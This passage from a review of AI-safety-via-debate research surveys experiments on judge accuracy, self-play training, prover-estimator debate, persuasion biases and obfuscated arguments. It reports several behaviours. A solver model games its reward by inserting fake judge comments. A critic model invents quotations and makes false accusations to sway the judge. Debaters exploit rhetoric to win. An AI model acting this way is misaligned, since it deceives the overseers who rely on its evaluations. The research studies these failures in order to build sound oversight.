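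Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence that optimal play produces truthful information. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so play was still far from optimal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds that the trend is ambiguous among the strongest debaters, at the level of GPT-4.

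The honest side's advantage may also have come from the models rather than the game. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work less well with deceptive ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. A model that is bad at lying will lose when it has to lie, even if a more skilled liar could win.

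### When the judge can see everything

If debate helped judges only by giving them quotations, it would be less useful for questions that are hard because of the reasoning they require. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But on tasks with no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

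Two years later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offered a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference with the other two.

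In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, which fits the first test, but the pairs worked on different tasks.

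Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, and nearly all of the effect came from the critic's opening statement. The PSPACE theorem depends on many alternating turns, so an experiment where one turn is enough gives little evidence about it. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree with the solution, in which case both debaters could win, so their game was not zero-sum.

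### Self-play on hidden stories

Training debaters is harder than prompting them. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at training, in which the judge also learned from questions with known answers. The training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report one. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on QuALITY questions and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They first adjusted the judge because it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though consultants were right only half the time.

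At each turn in training, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The program played out the debate from both and recorded the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the average confidences that follow the two speeches, training aimed for a model that preferred the first speech with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(r_0-r_1)}},\qquad \gamma=7.$$

A speech that leaves the judge 70% confident should therefore win about two times in three against one that leaves the judge 60% confident. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so the debater learns only from what persuades the judge.

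The fully trained debater beat the version from before this self-play in 82.5% of their debates. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated itself than when the earlier version debated itself. This gain was small but highly statistically significant ($p<10^{-6}$), so debate passes the first test on this task. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

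The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before training, whereas 98% of the material the trained consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' success also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, but the consultants' success carried over much less.

Refutation, however, contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side who never saw each other's arguments. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, gave the same accuracy as debates with two. The judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers.

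Arnesen and colleagues ranked their debaters by having versions from different stages of training debate each other. These matches show that later versions beat earlier ones, but not how well a new opponent would do against the final version. They also warn that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a larger experiment. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, and Bob gets up to 150 words to criticise her solution. Alice and Bob are the same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers knew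 the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

In a comparison run, Alice trained without Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without him it peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answers. The lack of decline matters more than the two-point gain, because developers cannot tell when to stop training on tasks without an answer key.

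Other results from the experiment also support debate. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and she ended up about as accurate as before. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, a rebuttal from Alice offset much of the loss, though it made no difference with the ordinary judge. This is one of the few results in which an extra turn helped.

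But Bob remained dishonest. He learned to attack every solution, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct ones. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. The rules reward him for this, but it makes Alice's accuracy depend on a judge who can resist misleading objections.

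In the preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost every problem. Better play by Bob therefore made the verdict worse, which is the opposite of what the first test requires. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The word limit restricts them, but it also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. With the limit, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same as both players improved.

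The researchers ran a check similar, but not identical, to the second test. They matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and did the same for Bob. Alice stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob after about 25%, and neither seemed to cycle through strategies as the players in the hiding game did. But all these opponents came from a single training run, so they could share the same blind spots.

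In another trial, Bob trained on a fixed set of Alice's solutions and was rewarded according to the correct answers. He quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The Bob from ordinary training may therefore have stopped improving because the judge was hard to persuade, even though he could have learned to recognise more errors. Because the Bob in this trial was rewarded for being right rather than for beating Alice, the trial doesn't measure how far a new opponent could exploit her.

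No experiment described so far measures that, although researchers could run the second test on any of these trained models. They would also have to freeze Bob and check whether a new Alice could do better by lying to him.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a similar experiment from 2026, in which Wells and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems. Debate training again made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments' results partly to the problems, most of which the model could solve before training.

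The studies also conflict on whether the critic has to be trained. Gould and colleagues selected the best of many samples instead of training, and found that adding a critic helped but choosing stronger critiques added little. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues called joint training essential because, in their preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. If a fixed critic is enough, the benefit comes from having a second opinion, and the results provide little evidence about an equilibrium between two players who adapt to each other.

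### A failed trial of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report what they describe as the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions. The main claim in each debate was that a given answer was correct, and a stronger model replaced the human judge.

The estimator's penalty for assigning a subclaim the probability $p$ was $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the stronger model judged the subclaim true and 0 if not. Assigning 50% always gives a penalty of 0.25. In a sample debate after training, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%, although it had access to the whole story. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend.

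The prover learned even less. Its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, and its average reward was mostly negative or near zero. Its subclaims were often barely relevant to the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the theorem's incentives don't produce equilibria that gradient training can learn, and that this failure isn't merely a matter of scale. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations, and training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. The prover scarcely changed, which means it didn't respond to the protocol's incentives, so the result doesn't reveal a flaw in them. The trial also replaced the theorem's rewards with rewards based on a stronger model's labels.

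The result shows that the protocol requires skills that small models lack. A prover must split a claim into relevant parts, and an estimator must assign sensible probabilities to free-form sentences. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone until its estimates are reliable, and only then starting the game.

### When persuasion beats truth

All the training experiments used models as judges. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that people are better judges in some ways, though still easy to sway.

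In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one. The debaters had no special access to the answer and no tool for verifying quotations. The researchers chose the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

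Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. In one variant, the accuracy of groups of judges whose votes carried different weights rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

The human result is real progress from a bad start, but the honest debater still lost more than four debates in ten, compared with about one in eight in the study by Khan and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tasks and judges differ, but it suggests that much of the success in that earlier study depended on quotations the judge could trust.

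In the other study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested rhetoric directly. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression. Among 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single technique had a significant effect by itself.

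The technique helped whichever side used it, right or wrong. At an equilibrium, both debaters would use every trick that works, and the tricks might largely cancel out. Liu and colleagues gave them to only one side, so we can't infer from their result who would win at equilibrium. They also kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the average effect is larger than it would be for an arbitrary trick. Still, the effect is much larger than the difference honesty makes in some obfuscated debates, such as the example with 1,024 leaves, where an honest Alice gained only a tenth of a percentage point.

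The same concern applies to the one-sided set-up in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025). One model argued forcefully for a falsehood, and another had to explain the truth in neutral terms without trying to persuade. An honest debater trying to win would also try to persuade.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people and language models as persuaders in conversations without an opponent. In the experiment that included both, people had a significant advantage when they argued for the truth, but models did not. People were least successful when they argued for claims they knew to be false. If models don't share this weakness, a debate can't rely on liars giving themselves away, and exposing them is left entirely to the opponent.

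### Why these tasks say little about obfuscation

None of these experiments tests obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou set out to study a protocol designed to prevent them, but they acknowledge that they built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

Debates about hidden stories cannot test obfuscated arguments because they withhold information only from the judge, whereas the debaters themselves don't know where the flaw in an obfuscated argument is. In a QuALITY debate, both debaters can read the whole story, and a false statement about the plot usually conflicts with a passage that the honest debater can find and quote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, points out that hiding information also leaves the judge's ability to reason unchanged. Using weaker models as judges may come closer to the real gap in ability,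 but these models can follow arguments so poorly that their verdicts are mostly noise.

Multiple-choice questions make the honest debater's task easier still, because it receives the right answer at the start and can win by giving evidence for it, without finding a flaw in the other side's case. That may be why two consultants who never replied to each other came within two points of a debate. The debates were also short enough for the judge to read in full. Two or three short speeches leave a dishonest debater no room for the ten levels of subclaims it needs to hide one false step among 1,024.

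The tasks without hidden information come closer to testing obfuscation, but debaters can find most of the flaws in wrong answers. A single failing input refutes the claim that a program works. In the mathematics experiment, Bob can solve the problem himself and argue for a different final answer even if he never finds Alice's mistake. The judge can also try to solve the problem, since it solved about two thirds of them without help. Obfuscation could still have occurred in some of these debates, but nobody measured how often Bob knew that an answer was wrong and couldn't say why.

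With *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of long solutions with annotated errors, researchers could check whether a critic pointed to a real error or merely persuaded the judge that there was one. If accuracy dropped on harder questions, they could also check whether the judge was making more random mistakes, which would leave honesty the better strategy, or whether false arguments had begun to work as well as true ones. But the annotations cover only errors that experts found.

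A direct test needs flaws that the experimenters know about and the debaters cannot find. The experimenters could create such flaws by multiplying two large secret primes, asking whether the product is prime, and letting Alice argue that none of 1,024 intervals contains a factor. They would know which interval made her argument false. They could also mix in real primes, for which the same argument would be sound. Under the older rules, a trained Bob should pick the interval that contains a factor about once in 1,024 debates, and Alice should learn that lying lowers her expected reward very little. Under prover-estimator debate, Bob should learn to give each interval a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of containing no factor when the number is composite, and Alice should gain nothing by lying.
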